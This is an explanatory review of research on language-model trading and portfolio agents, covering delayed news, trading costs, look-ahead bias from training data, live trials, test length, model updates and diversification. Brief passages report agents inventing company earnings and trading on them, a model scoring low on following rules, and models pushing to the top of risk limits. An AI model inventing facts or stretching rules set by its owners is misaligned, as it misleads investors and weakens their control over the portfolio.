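An investor who decides once a week loses nearly three-quarters of an edge that halves in a day, but only 8% of one that halves in a month.

### Ten stocks and a four-week delay

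In *When News Gets Old*, Song and Xiang (2026) tested how the age of news affects a portfolio. They simulated weekly decisions from 2023 to 2025 for ten large American stocks, including Apple, Boeing and Coca-Cola. GPT-4.1 mini labelled excerpts from the companies' quarterly and annual reports as favourable, neutral or unfavourable. Each week a decision maker saw the labels, recent returns and current holdings, and could either keep its holdings or pick from 56 fixed portfolios, such as 40% in one stock with the rest spread equally. Trades took place at the next week's first market open and cost 10 basis points of the amount bought or sold.

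Song and Xiang used GPT-4.1 mini again as the decision maker in one set of runs. In the other, they used a program trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which learns from the rewards its past choices earned. They delivered the reports on time, one week late or four weeks late. They also varied whether the decision maker kept old labels, kept them and saw the age of each report, or lost them once a report was more than eight weeks old. The table gives average yearly returns after costs, and turnover for the four-week delay.

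| Decision maker and inputs | No delay | 1 week | 4 weeks | Turnover (times a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 17.63% | 17.63% | 17.63% | 1.1 |
| Buy and hold | 17.19% | 17.19% | 17.19% | 0.0 |
| LLM, no news | 18.02% | 18.02% | 18.02% | 21.0 |
| LLM, all news | 17.60% | 16.19% | 16.02% | 18.9 |
| LLM, news with its age | 16.73% | 13.26% | 17.17% | 13.0 |
| LLM, old news removed | 20.16% | 18.35% | 18.43% | 19.0 |
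| RL, no news | 19.07% | 19.07% | 19.07% | 25.1 |
| RL, all news | 16.22% | 16.95% | 17.81% | 23.7 |
| RL, news with its age | 15.41% | 15.11% | 18.02% | 24.8 |
| RL, old news removed | 18.54% | 19.20% | 18.03% | 25.4 |

With a four-week delay, the LLM's portfolio earned 18.43% a year without old news and 16.02% with it. Song and Xiang conclude that filtering out old news is a practical part of designing such a portfolio. The LLM's decision on 29 December 2023 to put 40% of the portfolio in Boeing shows why filtering might help, because the favourable label on the company came from a report more than nine weeks old.

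The evidence is much weaker than the ranking suggests. Song and Xiang made 36 yearly comparisons of the effects of filtering or of adding the age of the news, and the 95% confidence interval included zero in all of them. For the LLM at the four-week delay, filtering added 4.34 percentage points in 2023, subtracted 3.93 in 2024 and added 6.83 in 2025. The interval for 2024 ran from −24.10 to +13.41, so the test could have missed even a large effect.

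Filtering also left the LLM with little news to use. A quarterly report that arrives four weeks late and expires at eight weeks is usable for only about four weeks in thirteen, and the filter did remove roughly 70% of the non-neutral labels. The LLM's return with filtered news was 18.43%, close to the 18.02% it earned with no news. This was 0.80 points above equal weights, but the Sharpe ratio was 1.12 against 1.13, so risk rose at least in proportion to return.

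The delays had no consistent effect on returns. The RL programs that kept all the news did better as the delay grew, although a longer delay should lower returns if fresh news is valuable. Song and Xiang also let a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, choose the portfolios. Showing it the age of the reports raised its return by 5.35 points in 2023 but lowered it by 4.36 in 2025. Ten stocks over three years are too few to show how fast a report loses its value, and the researchers had already looked at results from all three years in earlier work.

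### What weekly trading can cost

The study is more informative about costs. The RL program that was given the age of the news traded 24.75 times its portfolio's value in a year, so a fee of 10 basis points on each trade came to about 2.5% of that value. The recorded fees were slightly higher, at 2.64% of the starting capital, because the portfolio grew during the year.

Song and Xiang then replayed the same decisions with the fee raised to 30 basis points, and the return fell from 18.02% to 12.32%. Buying and holding still earned 17.19%. The higher fee cost an extra 0.2% of each dollar traded, which should reduce the final value to 1.1802 × 0.998^24.75, or about 1.123 times the starting capital, close to the replay's result. By the same arithmetic, the program's lead over buying and holding disappears at a fee of about 13 basis points.

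A program that decides once a week can still have high turnover. This program traded an average of 48% of its portfolio's value a week, compared with 13% per decision for the invented portfolio. Moving the 40% position from one stock to another means selling a third of the portfolio and buying a third.

Daily systems are even more exposed to trading costs. At a cost of 0.1% per trade, Yerra and Allam's daily portfolio gained 307.2% from 2019 to 2023, compared with 243.6% for holding all 30 stocks. At 0.2%, it lost that lead. Wang found a weak relation between GPT-5.6 Luna's reading of headlines and the next day's returns, but 82% of the top-ranked stocks changed every day, and a cost of 2.7 basis points per trade would have eliminated the gain.

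### Which investors can afford to wait

Lower cost is the strongest argument for deciding rarely. In the hypothetical portfolio, four decisions a year would cost $40, while daily decisions would cost $2,500. A quarterly signal can therefore be much weaker than a daily one and still earn enough to cover its trading costs.

Waiting can also reduce noise. If a model's daily scores for bonds each have an independent error of 0.4, the average of five has an error of about 0.18. The errors are rarely independent, though. Kargarzadeh found that 55% of articles were follow-ups to a story already running, so a weekly average may mostly count the same story several times.

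The other benefit of a slower signal is time for review, which in some designs doesn't delay trading. An agent that decides after the close can't trade until morning, so a person has the evening to notice that the model missed a "not" in the central bank's statement. This helps only if someone reads the source and not just the model's summary.

These arguments work for an investor who holds shares and bonds for years, borrows nothing and reviews long-term targets each quarter, because the relevant facts change slowly and a delay of a day or a week hardly matters. The arguments may also work for a fund that picks stocks monthly from filings and accumulated news, if the effect Didisheim and colleagues found has persisted since 2022.

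Lower trading costs don't justify a daily or weekly signal for a fund that trades on earnings or breaking news. Most of the measurable reaction is over by the next open, and a cheaper trade doesn't help if the expected gain is zero. Weekly tactical shifts between asset classes are harder to judge. They could work if the signal lasts for months and the shifts are small, but Song and Xiang's results give little reason to expect a profit.

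Infrequent signals are most dangerous for investors who can't sit through a fall, such as those who have borrowed or have promised to limit their losses. In early 2020 the American market lost a third of its value in 23 trading days, during which a weekly agent would make four or five decisions. Wang's agents had 69% of their money in shares at the peak on 19 February and 14% at the low on 23 March. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they held only 42% in shares. Selling spared them part of the fall, but an investor with a loan to repay might not have lasted until the next weekly decision.

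## How far can backtests and live trials be trusted?

Wang's agents sold near the bottom of the 2020 crash, although every model in the test had a training cut-off of December 2023 or later. Its training text very probably described the recovery. A backtest, which tests a strategy on historical data, should show how an investor would have done at the time, but a model trained on later text may already contain information about what happened next. This is a form of look-ahead bias, the use of information that was not available at the time. Headlines with the wrong time stamp cause the same bias, but correcting a time stamp is much easier than removing an event from a trained model.

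### What a model may know about the past

Training adjusts a language model's parameters to better predict the next word in its training text. Suppose that text includes many articles that describe 2022 as a bad year for technology companies and a good one for oil producers. If a developer then tests the model by having it score a January 2022 headline about an oil producer, those later articles make a favourable score more likely. This can happen even if the model never mentions a price or date, so a developer who checks the reasons it gives may see nothing wrong.

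Wang measured this knowledge by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training cut-off, the correlation fell to 0.25 and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On the 2022 periods, the correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

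Knowledge of this kind doesn't always improve trading. Luna's forecasts were no better when Wang included company names with the same price data. Over 43 pairs of runs, agents that saw real names and dates earned 1.3 percentage points more than agents that didn't, mostly because they held more shares overall. Wang warns that an agent might make more use of what it knows if it were asked other questions.

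Lookahead bias therefore has to be measured for each task. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes estimating how likely it is that a model's training data included each outcome, then checking whether the model's forecasts are more accurate where that likelihood is high. For Llama-3.3-70B, this relation disappeared for outcomes after the training cut-off in December 2023, as it should if memorization was the cause.

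### Training models only on older text

The cleanest remedy is a model whose training text ends before the test begins. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. The models then labelled 61,290 company headlines as good, bad or neutral. A portfolio that bought on good news and bet against bad news had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 when each year's headlines were labelled by the previous year's model, and 3.65 when the 2024 model labelled them all.

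Yan and colleagues also isolated the cases where the two sets of labels differed. The differences alone predicted the next day's returns, with each standard deviation corresponding to 26.4 basis points. The 2024 model had no better headlines, so its extra accuracy probably came from its later training text.

These models have only 1.3 billion parameters each. The 2024 version scored 23.7% on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, so it did no better than guessing. Such a model can label a headline but would be a poor choice for interpreting a central bank statement and dividing a portfolio. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a system of 44 agents for setting an institution's long-term allocation. It notes that dated versions of the leading commercial models are generally not available.

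*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) proposes a correction that needs no retraining. The method first prompts the model to predict from memory, then subtracts that prediction from the one the model makes when given the documents. It presumably can't correct for memories that the prompt doesn't bring out.

### Hiding names and dates

A cheaper remedy is to hide the company and year from the model. In *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, Jeon and Lee (2026) replaced the names of all S&P 500 companies with codes such as STOCK_0026 and masked their products and executives. Four agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each stock for price trend, news, price extremes and exposure to market risk. A neural network combined the scores with the agents' written reasons, and a program trained by reinforcement learning then divided the money among 20 stocks, with trading costs of 10 basis points.

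Over 145 trading days in 2025, the system had an average Sharpe ratio of 1.40, compared with 0.64 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The system earned 32.2% and SPY earned 8.5%, but the system's largest drawdown was 32%, compared with 19% for SPY. When Jeon and Lee extended the test to 397 days by adding 2024, the system had a Sharpe ratio of 0.69 and SPY had 1.06. For the longer test, they had trained the system on an earlier period and chosen new settings. Over the same months of 2025, this version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.02, compared with 1.40 in the first test.

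The study provides little evidence about memory, because Jeon and Lee never ran the same system with the real names. They did randomly shuffle the final scores among the stocks, which removed almost all of the scores' correlation with returns. This shows that the scores contained some information about returns, but not whether it came from analysis or memory, since shuffling would destroy both. The language model also contributed only modestly to the result, as the system still had a Sharpe ratio of 1.14 without it.

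A more basic weakness of masking is that the remaining text can still reveal the company or the date. A company that reports record demand for AI chips is easy to identify even when a code replaces its name, and a headline about a pandemic closing airports reveals the year. Stricter masking removes these clues, but it also removes facts that an investor would have used.

### Restricting the evidence and testing after the cut-off

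Developers can also restrict a model to documents that were available on the date of the decision. *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stamps every record with the time an investor could first have obtained it, and the agent can see the record only from then on. A company's quarterly report becomes available at the minute the American securities regulator accepted it, not at the end of the quarter it covers. Economic statistics appear as first published, without later revisions, and news articles arrive with a 30-minute delay.

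This rule covers only what the developer supplies, and the model may still have learned about later events in training. Ang and colleagues combine dated documents with masking and still don't claim to have eliminated the bias. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't remove what it has learned either. Cai and colleagues therefore ran their test from 2 March to 1 May 2026, after the training cut-off of every model involved, and issued a certificate for each run stating whether it passed the checks for leaked information.

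Cai and colleagues tested an agent that manages $1 million in S&P 500 shares. Six analyst agents score up to 50 stocks, another model (the constructor) sets the weights, and ordinary code enforces the limits. The agent buys at the price sellers ask and sells at the price buyers offer. To compare constructors fairly, Cai and colleagues gave five models the same saved analyst scores. Each model built a portfolio on the first day and held it. In a separate test, the models rebalanced every day. The table shows returns after costs over the 44 trading days.

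| Constructor | Held, GPT-5 analysts | Held, DeepSeek analysts | Rebalanced daily, DeepSeek analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 7.0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.8% | 6.4% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11.1% | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8.3% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.1% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Equal weights in the top-scored stocks | 7.2% | 8.0% | – |
| SPY | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Four of the five models beat equal weights when they used scores from GPT-5 analysts, but none did with scores from DeepSeek analysts. Cai and colleagues conclude that the quality of the analysis matters more than the model that sets the weights. The ranking of the models that set the weights is much less reliable. GPT-5 came first in both tests where it held its portfolio and last when it rebalanced daily. All the held portfolios started on the same day, so a few strongly rising stocks could explain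 most of the differences.

Cai and colleagues call their returns upper bounds because the simulation omits market impact. They also disclose that they revised their prompts on data that overlapped with the test period. Revising prompts this way can leak future information into a test even when the model's training data contains none. Ang and colleagues credit Koijen and Levy with one way to avoid this problem, which is to adjust the prompts on the first half of a quarter and test them on earnings announcements in the second half.

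### Live contests and forward tests

Live trading removes look-ahead bias because nobody can have written about the outcome yet. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), the American company Nof1 runs a contest, Alpha Arena, in which several models each trade real money without human intervention and the public can check their profits and losses.

The most informative recent trial, *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), compares backtests, paper trading and real-money trading. The researchers started with 32 trading methods, six of them built on language models. They backtested these on 2025 data, then traded the better ones on paper from 4 June to 21 September 2026, and from 24 August they also traded four of them with real money. Fees were 0.10% per trade for purchases and 0.05% for bets on a falling price. The table gives returns for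 the 29 days when all three tests overlapped. Only Qwen is a language model, and the others are conventional machine-learning methods.

| Method | Backtest | Paper trading | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 6.2% | 10.1% | 3.7% |
| LSTM | −2.3% | −0.5% | −0.3% |
| XGBoost | −3.6% | 0.3% | −0.8% |
| TRA | −9.2% | −10.8% | −14.7% |
| Holding Bitcoin | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% |

None of the four beat holding Bitcoin, although Yu and colleagues had picked them for their strong paper-trading results up to that point. The previous year's backtests were an even worse guide. Qwen lost 69% in the 2025 backtest but gained 38% in paper trading, more than Bitcoin's 30%. Of eight conventional methods that had been profitable in 2025, only two made money in paper trading.

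Over the same 110 days, Qwen returned 38% in paper trading but 11% in a backtest. Across all 14 methods, the size of the gap between the two tests had almost no correlation with delay, even though the agents with memory and several steps took almost nine minutes on average to get an order executed. The language models may also have made different decisions the second time.

Larger trials don't look better. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents that customers funded with real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. A second group traded from June to August, mostly with simulated money. Neither group showed any ability to predict the direction of prices. The second group lost money and did worse than a benchmark of ordinary retail traders. In *LiveOption* (2026), which tests agents on options trading, typical returns were negative in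 every task.

Wang's replay of 2026 covers 217 trading days for shares, a period that falls partly or wholly after each model's training cut-off. The six models had average returns between −0.6% and 8.1%, compared with 12.1% for SPY and 19.0% for a simple trend-following rule. The agents kept 43% of their money in cash on average, which explains part of the shortfall in a rising market.

To separate that effect from skill, Wang estimated each run's beta and alpha. Beta measures how much a portfolio moves with the market, and alpha is the return left after subtracting what the market and common investment styles would have earned. None of the 91 runs in 2020, 2022 and 2026 had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The agents' trades also did no better than the same trades in randomly chosen stocks from the same sector.

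### How long a test has to run

A test that lasts a few weeks can't say much about skill, however carefully the researchers run it. Let μ be a strategy's true average annual return above the risk-free rate, and σ its volatility. The Sharpe ratio S is μ/σ. If returns are independent, the average measured over T years has a standard error of σ/√T. The t-statistic, which gives the distance from zero in standard errors, is then approximately

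t ≈ μ / (σ/√T) = S√T

Researchers usually ask for a t of at least 2, which a strategy with no skill reaches by luck about 2% of the time. The expected t reaches 2 after (2/S)² years, but a test of that length still fails half the time. The last column of the table therefore gives the time needed for an 80% chance of reaching 2.

| True Sharpe ratio | Expected t after 44 trading days | After 102 trading days | Years to an expected t of 2 | Years for an 80% chance |
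|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.27 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.91 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Steward's paper trading lasted 102 trading days, or about five months. In that time, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which would please most investors, has only about a 9% chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2. Jeon and Lee's Sharpe ratio of 1.40 over 145 days gives a t-statistic of about 1.1. They ran the system with 20 different random seeds, but all 20 runs covered the same 145 days, so the extra runs show how stable the training was but add no market history.

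The formula agrees well with Wang's data. It gives a standard error of about 1 for a Sharpe ratio measured over one year, so the 95% interval should be 3.9 wide. Wang estimated the interval by resampling actual returns and got a median width of 3.9.

Asset allocation is harder still to test, because the owner wants to know whether the model improves on plain rebalancing, not on cash. S is then the average gain over the rebalanced portfolio, divided by the volatility of that gain. If the model adds 0.5% a year and the gain has a volatility of 2%, S is 0.25 and the expected t reaches 2 after 64 years.

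Contests also make it more likely that some agent will look skilled by chance. If 20 agents with no skill compete and their results are independent, there is a 37% chance that at least one has a t-statistic above 2. Researchers can correct for the number of comparisons. In *LiveOption*, only one difference, the widest gap in the trades around earnings, remained significant after the correction.

Scoring each decision separately gives more evidence than a single return for the whole portfolio. Wang scored 9,101 purchases and sales by the stock's performance relative to SPY over the next five days. The average was −0.10%, with a 95% interval from −0.30% to 0.09%, which makes a large undetected skill unlikely. An institution that makes 40 decisions in ten years has too few to estimate its skill this precisely.

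### Why the same prompt can give different portfolios

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Even at zero, where the model should always choose the most probable word, identical prompts may give different answers, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

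A provider's computers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added, which slightly changes the rounding. That can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally probable. In the invented portfolio, a score of +0.3 for bonds instead of +0.4 would move the target by one percentage point, or $1,000. A different word early in the answer also changes the text that follows, which can lead to a different argument and a different trade.

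Cai and colleagues ran their analysts three times for this reason. Wang has the best measurements from trading, though they don't isolate temperature zero. When Wang repeated 24 runs with the same model, period and seed, total return differed from the first run's by an average of 5.4 percentage points. Some of that may come from small changes to the code between runs. Two runs with different seeds, which also changed the codes that hid the companies' names, differed by 5.2 points. The average returns of the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a single run of each isn't enough to rank most of them.

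An owner can reduce this noise by running the model several times and averaging the portfolio weights, but averaging won't correct a mistake that appears in every run.

### When the provider changes the model

Providers update their models and eventually retire them. A validation applies only to the version and prompts tested, and a new version may behave differently even if it is better at most tasks. Wang's results include such a pair, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, both given the same instructions with company names hidden.

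| Period | Beta, Haiku 4.5 | Beta, Haiku 5.5 | Return, Haiku 4.5 | Return, Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 16.9% | 7.4% |
| 2022 | 0.58 | 0.01 | −5.3% | 1.4% |
| 2026 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 7.2% | 2.4% |

Each cell has only one run, so the returns are weak evidence. But the newer model took less than half as much market risk as Haiku 4.5 in all three periods. An owner who had tested the agent with Haiku 4.5 and then switched to the newer model would have had a much more cautious portfolio with the same instructions.

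Ang and colleagues recommend fixing the model version for each review cycle, periodically rerunning a standard set of tests, and archiving the prompts, outputs and version behind every decision. These steps show when the model has changed, but they work only while the provider keeps the old version available. Few models are likely to stay in use long enough to build a convincing record of their own. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2, whereas the training cut-offs of the two Haiku models are 11 months apart.

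### What returns leave out

An agent can invent a company's earnings, buy the shares on that basis, and still make money because the market rose. A benchmark that measures only returns would score it well. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this criticism early, in *Position*, after examining eight benchmarks for language models in finance. They judged that only one took safety risks into account. The others measured accuracy or investment results such as return, volatility and drawdown.

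Chen and colleagues proposed ten further measures. Some test whether the model invents facts, relies on outdated information, sounds too certain or is misled by manipulated text. Others test the whole system, including how far an early error spreads through later steps and what happens when a data source fails. The proposal has two weaknesses. The auditor is itself an agent working from prompts, so its verdicts need checking too, and the score for invented facts weights every error equally, so a wrong dividend counts as much as an invented bankruptcy.

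Newer benchmarks have fixed part of this. OpenPM checks the timing of every record and recalculates each result at up to twice the assumed trading cost. Unlike PortBench, it also enforces the investor's risk limits. Wang's benchmark separates skill from market exposure and compares each decision with random ones. *LiveMACE* (2026) scored five models on how they worked during a month of paper trading in April and May 2026, including how they used tools and memory and whether they followed rules. GPT-5.4 had the highest score for using tools (0.894 out of 1) but the second-lowest for following rules (0.634), a difference that a ranking by returns could hide.

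Neither OpenPM nor Wang tests agents with manipulated text or failing data sources. Both run one agent at a time against recorded prices. Wang adds a market-impact cost to large orders, but the agent's trades don't change the recorded prices, so neither test can show what happens when thousands of agents sell at once.

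## Can a language model balance a whole portfolio?

Most of the tests so far scored an agent on its returns or individual trades. But an investor who hands over a whole portfolio also depends on how the holdings behave together. An agent can pick ten good companies and still build a bad portfolio if the same news would hurt all ten.

### Counting holdings that move together

Correlation measures how closely two investments move together, from −1 (always in opposite directions) to 1 (always in step). Suppose a portfolio has N holdings of equal size, each with volatility σ, and the average correlation between them is ρ. The variance of the portfolio, which is the square of its volatility, is then

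variance = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

If the holdings were independent, ρ would be 0 and the variance would be σ²/N. The effective number of holdings is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Five chipmakers with an average correlation of 0.5 provide about as much diversification as 1.7 independent companies. If each has a volatility of 30%, the portfolio's volatility is 23%, compared with 13% for five independent companies.

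| Holdings | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The effective number of independent holdings in a portfolio can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between holdings, however many an investor adds. Correlations between shares tend to rise when markets fall, so 20 holdings that provide as much diversification as four independent ones in a quiet year may provide only as much as one or two in a crash.

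### Hourly decisions on 51 stocks

TradeArena, an open-source system for testing trading agents, includes a May 2026 test of how models handle correlated stocks. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 40 hourly decisions, about a week's worth, on 51 American stocks. The average absolute correlation between the stocks was 0.219, so holding all 51 in equal amounts would have given the diversification of four or five independent stocks. The published figure is 4.56, which is 1/0.219, the limit for a very large number of stocks. For 51 stocks, the formula gives 4.27.

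The table compares the models with a minimum-variance allocator, which uses past volatilities and correlations to find the least risky weights and doesn't use a language model. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared weights, so a higher number means a more concentrated portfolio.

| Allocator | Return | Largest drawdown | Herfindahl index | Risk edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.71% | 0.79% | 0.019 | 2,040 |
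| Minimum variance | −0.54% | 1.35% | 0.023 | 357 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.53% | 2.31% | 0.035 | 1,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | −2.23% | 2.93% | 0.045 | 2,924 |
| Fixed trading rule | −1.35% | 3.11% | 0.062 | 672 |

One divided by the concentration index gives the number of equal positions with the same concentration, which is about 43 for minimum variance, 29 for Gemini and 22 for GPT-5.5. The models held more concentrated portfolios than the minimum-variance allocator, but so did the fixed rule, which uses no language model. A week of returns is too short to rank the allocators.

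The last column must count individual changes by the risk code rather than rejected proposals, because GPT-5.5 has 2,924 edits and 51 stocks over 40 hours make only 2,040 stock decisions. TradeArena's risk code can cut the same proposal more than once. It caps each position, blocks decisions made with low confidence and scales everything down if the total is too large. A high count isn't a sign of poor diversification, since buying and holding all the stocks, the least concentrated strategy, had 2,040 edits.

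Alphabet, Google's parent company, has two share classes whose prices move almost identically, with a correlation of 0.994. At one point GPT-5.5's intended weights for the two added up to 160% of the portfolio, and the risk code cut them to 9.5%. The model's written reasons were mostly about recent rises in individual stocks and rarely mentioned diversification.

The software around the model may be partly responsible. By default, TradeArena takes the model's score for each stock, multiplies it by five and caps the result to set the intended weight. GPT-5.5's combined weight for Exxon and Chevron was exactly 160%, which is what two stocks capped at 80% each would give. If the test used the default rule, the model only gave each stock a high score, and a formula that ignores correlation turned those scores into the 160% weight.

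### PortBench and the equal-weight portfolio

*PortBench* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) is a broader test, covering 183 market series in six asset classes from 2015 to 2025, along with economic data and dated news. The first part has 6,269 questions on finance and portfolio management. In the second part, the model works through three steps to produce portfolio weights, and ordinary code then simulates the trades and measures the risk.

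Zhao and colleagues tested ten models, each with instructions for a conservative, a balanced and an aggressive investor. The models made monthly decisions in 2024, a normal year, and weekly decisions in three periods of market stress. In 65 of the 120 evaluations (54%), the model's portfolio had a higher Sharpe ratio than one with equal weights.

The results behind the total differed widely between periods. During the crash and recovery of 2020, 23 of 30 portfolios beat equal weights, with an average Sharpe ratio of 0.07 against −0.60 for equal weights. In the long decline of 2022, none did, and their average was −1.28 against −0.54. Equal weighting did about as badly in both periods, so the reversal came from the models' choices. The 30 portfolios in each period also faced the same market, so the 120 evaluations are closer to four independent tests than to 120.

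Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models don't consistently beat simple heuristics, and that high scores on the finance questions don't ensure good portfolios. Cai and colleagues cite *PortBench* as finding that 90% of the combinations of model and investor failed to beat equal weights. That figure presumably comes from an earlier version. In the October 2026 version, 46% of the evaluations failed.

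The models' portfolios in the 2024 test held an average of 73 assets, but most could have had lower estimated volatility without changing the assets, the share of each class or the cash. Zhao and colleagues made the weights equal within each asset class in all 330 portfolios. This lowered the volatility estimated from past prices by 8.5% on average, with reductions in 271 portfolios. About three-quarters of the difference in variance came from how assets in the same class moved together, and most of the rest came from the models' preference for assets that were volatile on their own.

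The reduction was 1.6% for conservative portfolios, 9.6% for balanced ones and 14.4% for aggressive ones. The models may have accepted some of the risk in return for a higher expected gain, so not all of it was necessarily waste. In 2024, portfolios that differed more from equal weights had higher volatility and deeper drawdowns, but also tended to have better Sharpe ratios. Differing from equal weights may be what hurt the models' portfolios in 2022, though the study doesn't test that directly.

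*PortBench* gave its models no tools or lasting memory. An agent with a tool for calculating correlations might do better if it used the tool.

### A taste for large, familiar and rising shares

Correlated holdings often come from a preference for one kind of company. For *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected daily stock recommendations from several commercial models before the outcomes were known. The recommended portfolios were undiversified and tilted towards large companies, shares that had recently risen, and shares that were expensive relative to book value.

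Altiorem's *AI managed household portfolios*, a summary of the study, reports that ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about 20 stocks and put 18–20% of the money in Nvidia. Gemini 2.5 Flash typically held four or five stocks. Chipmakers made up 41% of the portfolios on average. Without a limit on market risk, the average beta was 1.6, so a 10% fall in the market would typically mean a loss of about 16%.

Media coverage was a major predictor of what the models recommended. The companies they chose had nearly ten times as many news articles as the average company. Large companies attract more coverage, which explains some of the gap, but language models also learn from text, and there is far more text about Nvidia than about a regional water company. Developers who give a model more news may strengthen the preference for heavily covered companies.

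Over six months, the recommended stocks earned 1.75 percentage points more than the S&P 500. When Carlin and colleagues compared each stock with others of similar size, valuation and recent performance, the difference shrank to 0.64 points and was no longer statistically significant. An investor could therefore have earned most of the extra return without a model by buying large, rising technology shares.

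The prompt probably encouraged these choices. For the buy-and-hold portfolios, Carlin and colleagues asked for stocks that would beat a market index over a year, which rules out holding the whole index. They also limit their conclusions to an "untrained household investor, not a professional who might refine queries" (quoted in ThinkAdvisor, *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds*, 2026).

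*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) examines language models' advice on saving and investing over a lifetime, using prompts that ordinary adults had written for themselves. GPT-5.2's advice would have moved these people towards diversified share funds, larger savings buffers and a smaller proportion of shares as they aged, all of which standard economic theory recommends. Giving this kind of advice is closer to asset allocation than picking stocks is, and the models seem better at it.

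The chatbots were worse at maintaining an allocation. According to MIT Sloan, they let portfolios drift when they should have rebalanced them, and more structured prompts reduced the problem without solving it. In the invented portfolio, such a chatbot might recommend 60% in shares and then not rebalance when shares reach 64%. Ordinary code can do this rebalancing well.

Choukhmane and colleagues also found that the models recommended different proportions of shares to men and women, a bias unrelated to any stock. About two-thirds of the difference arose because men and women wrote different prompts, but one-third remained when the researchers attached a gender label to otherwise identical prompts. An owner's risk limits would not catch this, because both recommendations could lie well within them.

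### Do models keep to their limits?

Carlin and colleagues later added an instruction to keep beta between 0.9 and 1.1. The models then persistently chose portfolios near the top of that range, which shows that a limit can restrain a tilt toward high beta without removing it.

Cai and colleagues' *OpenPM* test provides the best measurements of compliance with portfolio limits. The instructions allowed at most 20 stocks, with at most 10% of the portfolio in any one. All 90 proposals met both limits before any code corrected them, and in 24 the largest position was exactly 10%.

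The code also limits each position to what the agent can trade easily, and the models had no direct access to that limit. The code cut at least one position in 37 of the 90 proposals. Qwen3-Max and GPT-4o mini made 33 of those proposals, and the other three models made four.

Cai and colleagues keep the code because it enforces limits that may not have been given to the model, and because compliance with two simple caps doesn't guarantee compliance with tighter limits or by another model. GPT-5.4's low score for following rules in *LiveMACE* supports their caution.

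A portfolio can also comply with these caps without being well diversified. GPT-4o mini held about ten stocks at nearly 10% each, which the caps allow. If ten such stocks have an average correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much diversification as about 1.8 independent stocks. A cap on each sector, or on the estimated volatility of the whole portfolio, would address the problem more directly.

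Errors can also occur earlier, when a language model in *OpenPM* converts an owner's description of their risk preference, such as "a cautious retiree", into numerical limits. If the conversion is uncertain, the system uses the balanced limits, which allow twice as much in one stock as the conservative ones. A retiree who expressed herself unclearly could then own a riskier portfolio than she wanted, and the compliance report would show no breach.

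### Who should set the weights?

The alternative to model-set weights is to let the model supply views, meaning expected returns, and have an optimiser calculate the weights. A standard optimiser maximises

expected return − (λ/2) × variance

where λ expresses how much the owner dislikes risk. Consider two shares that the model expects to earn 4% more than cash, each with a volatility of 20%, and set λ to 2. The best weight for each is 50% / (1 + ρ). If the shares are independent, the optimiser puts 50% in each. If they are Alphabet's two share classes, with a correlation of 0.994, it puts about 25% in each, so the pair gets roughly the weight of one company. The model doesn't have to notice that they are nearly the same investment.

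An optimiser that uses a model's views needs limits as much as the model does, because slight differences between those views can produce extreme portfolios. Suppose the model forecasts a return of 4.1% for one class and 3.9% for the other. The same calculation then recommends putting 233% of the portfolio in the first and betting 183% against the second, because it treats a meaningless difference as a nearly riskless profit. If the owner forbids both borrowing and betting against shares, the calculation recommends 51% in the first class and nothing in the second, which is harmless here.

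The optimiser can't repair a model's bad views either. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) tested four models on stock predictions with three styles of prompt and found recurring failures of reasoning, such as financial misconceptions, errors carried over from earlier steps and reliance on outdated information. If a model is too optimistic about every company in the news, the optimiser will divide the money among those companies more sensibly, but it won't correct the excess optimism.

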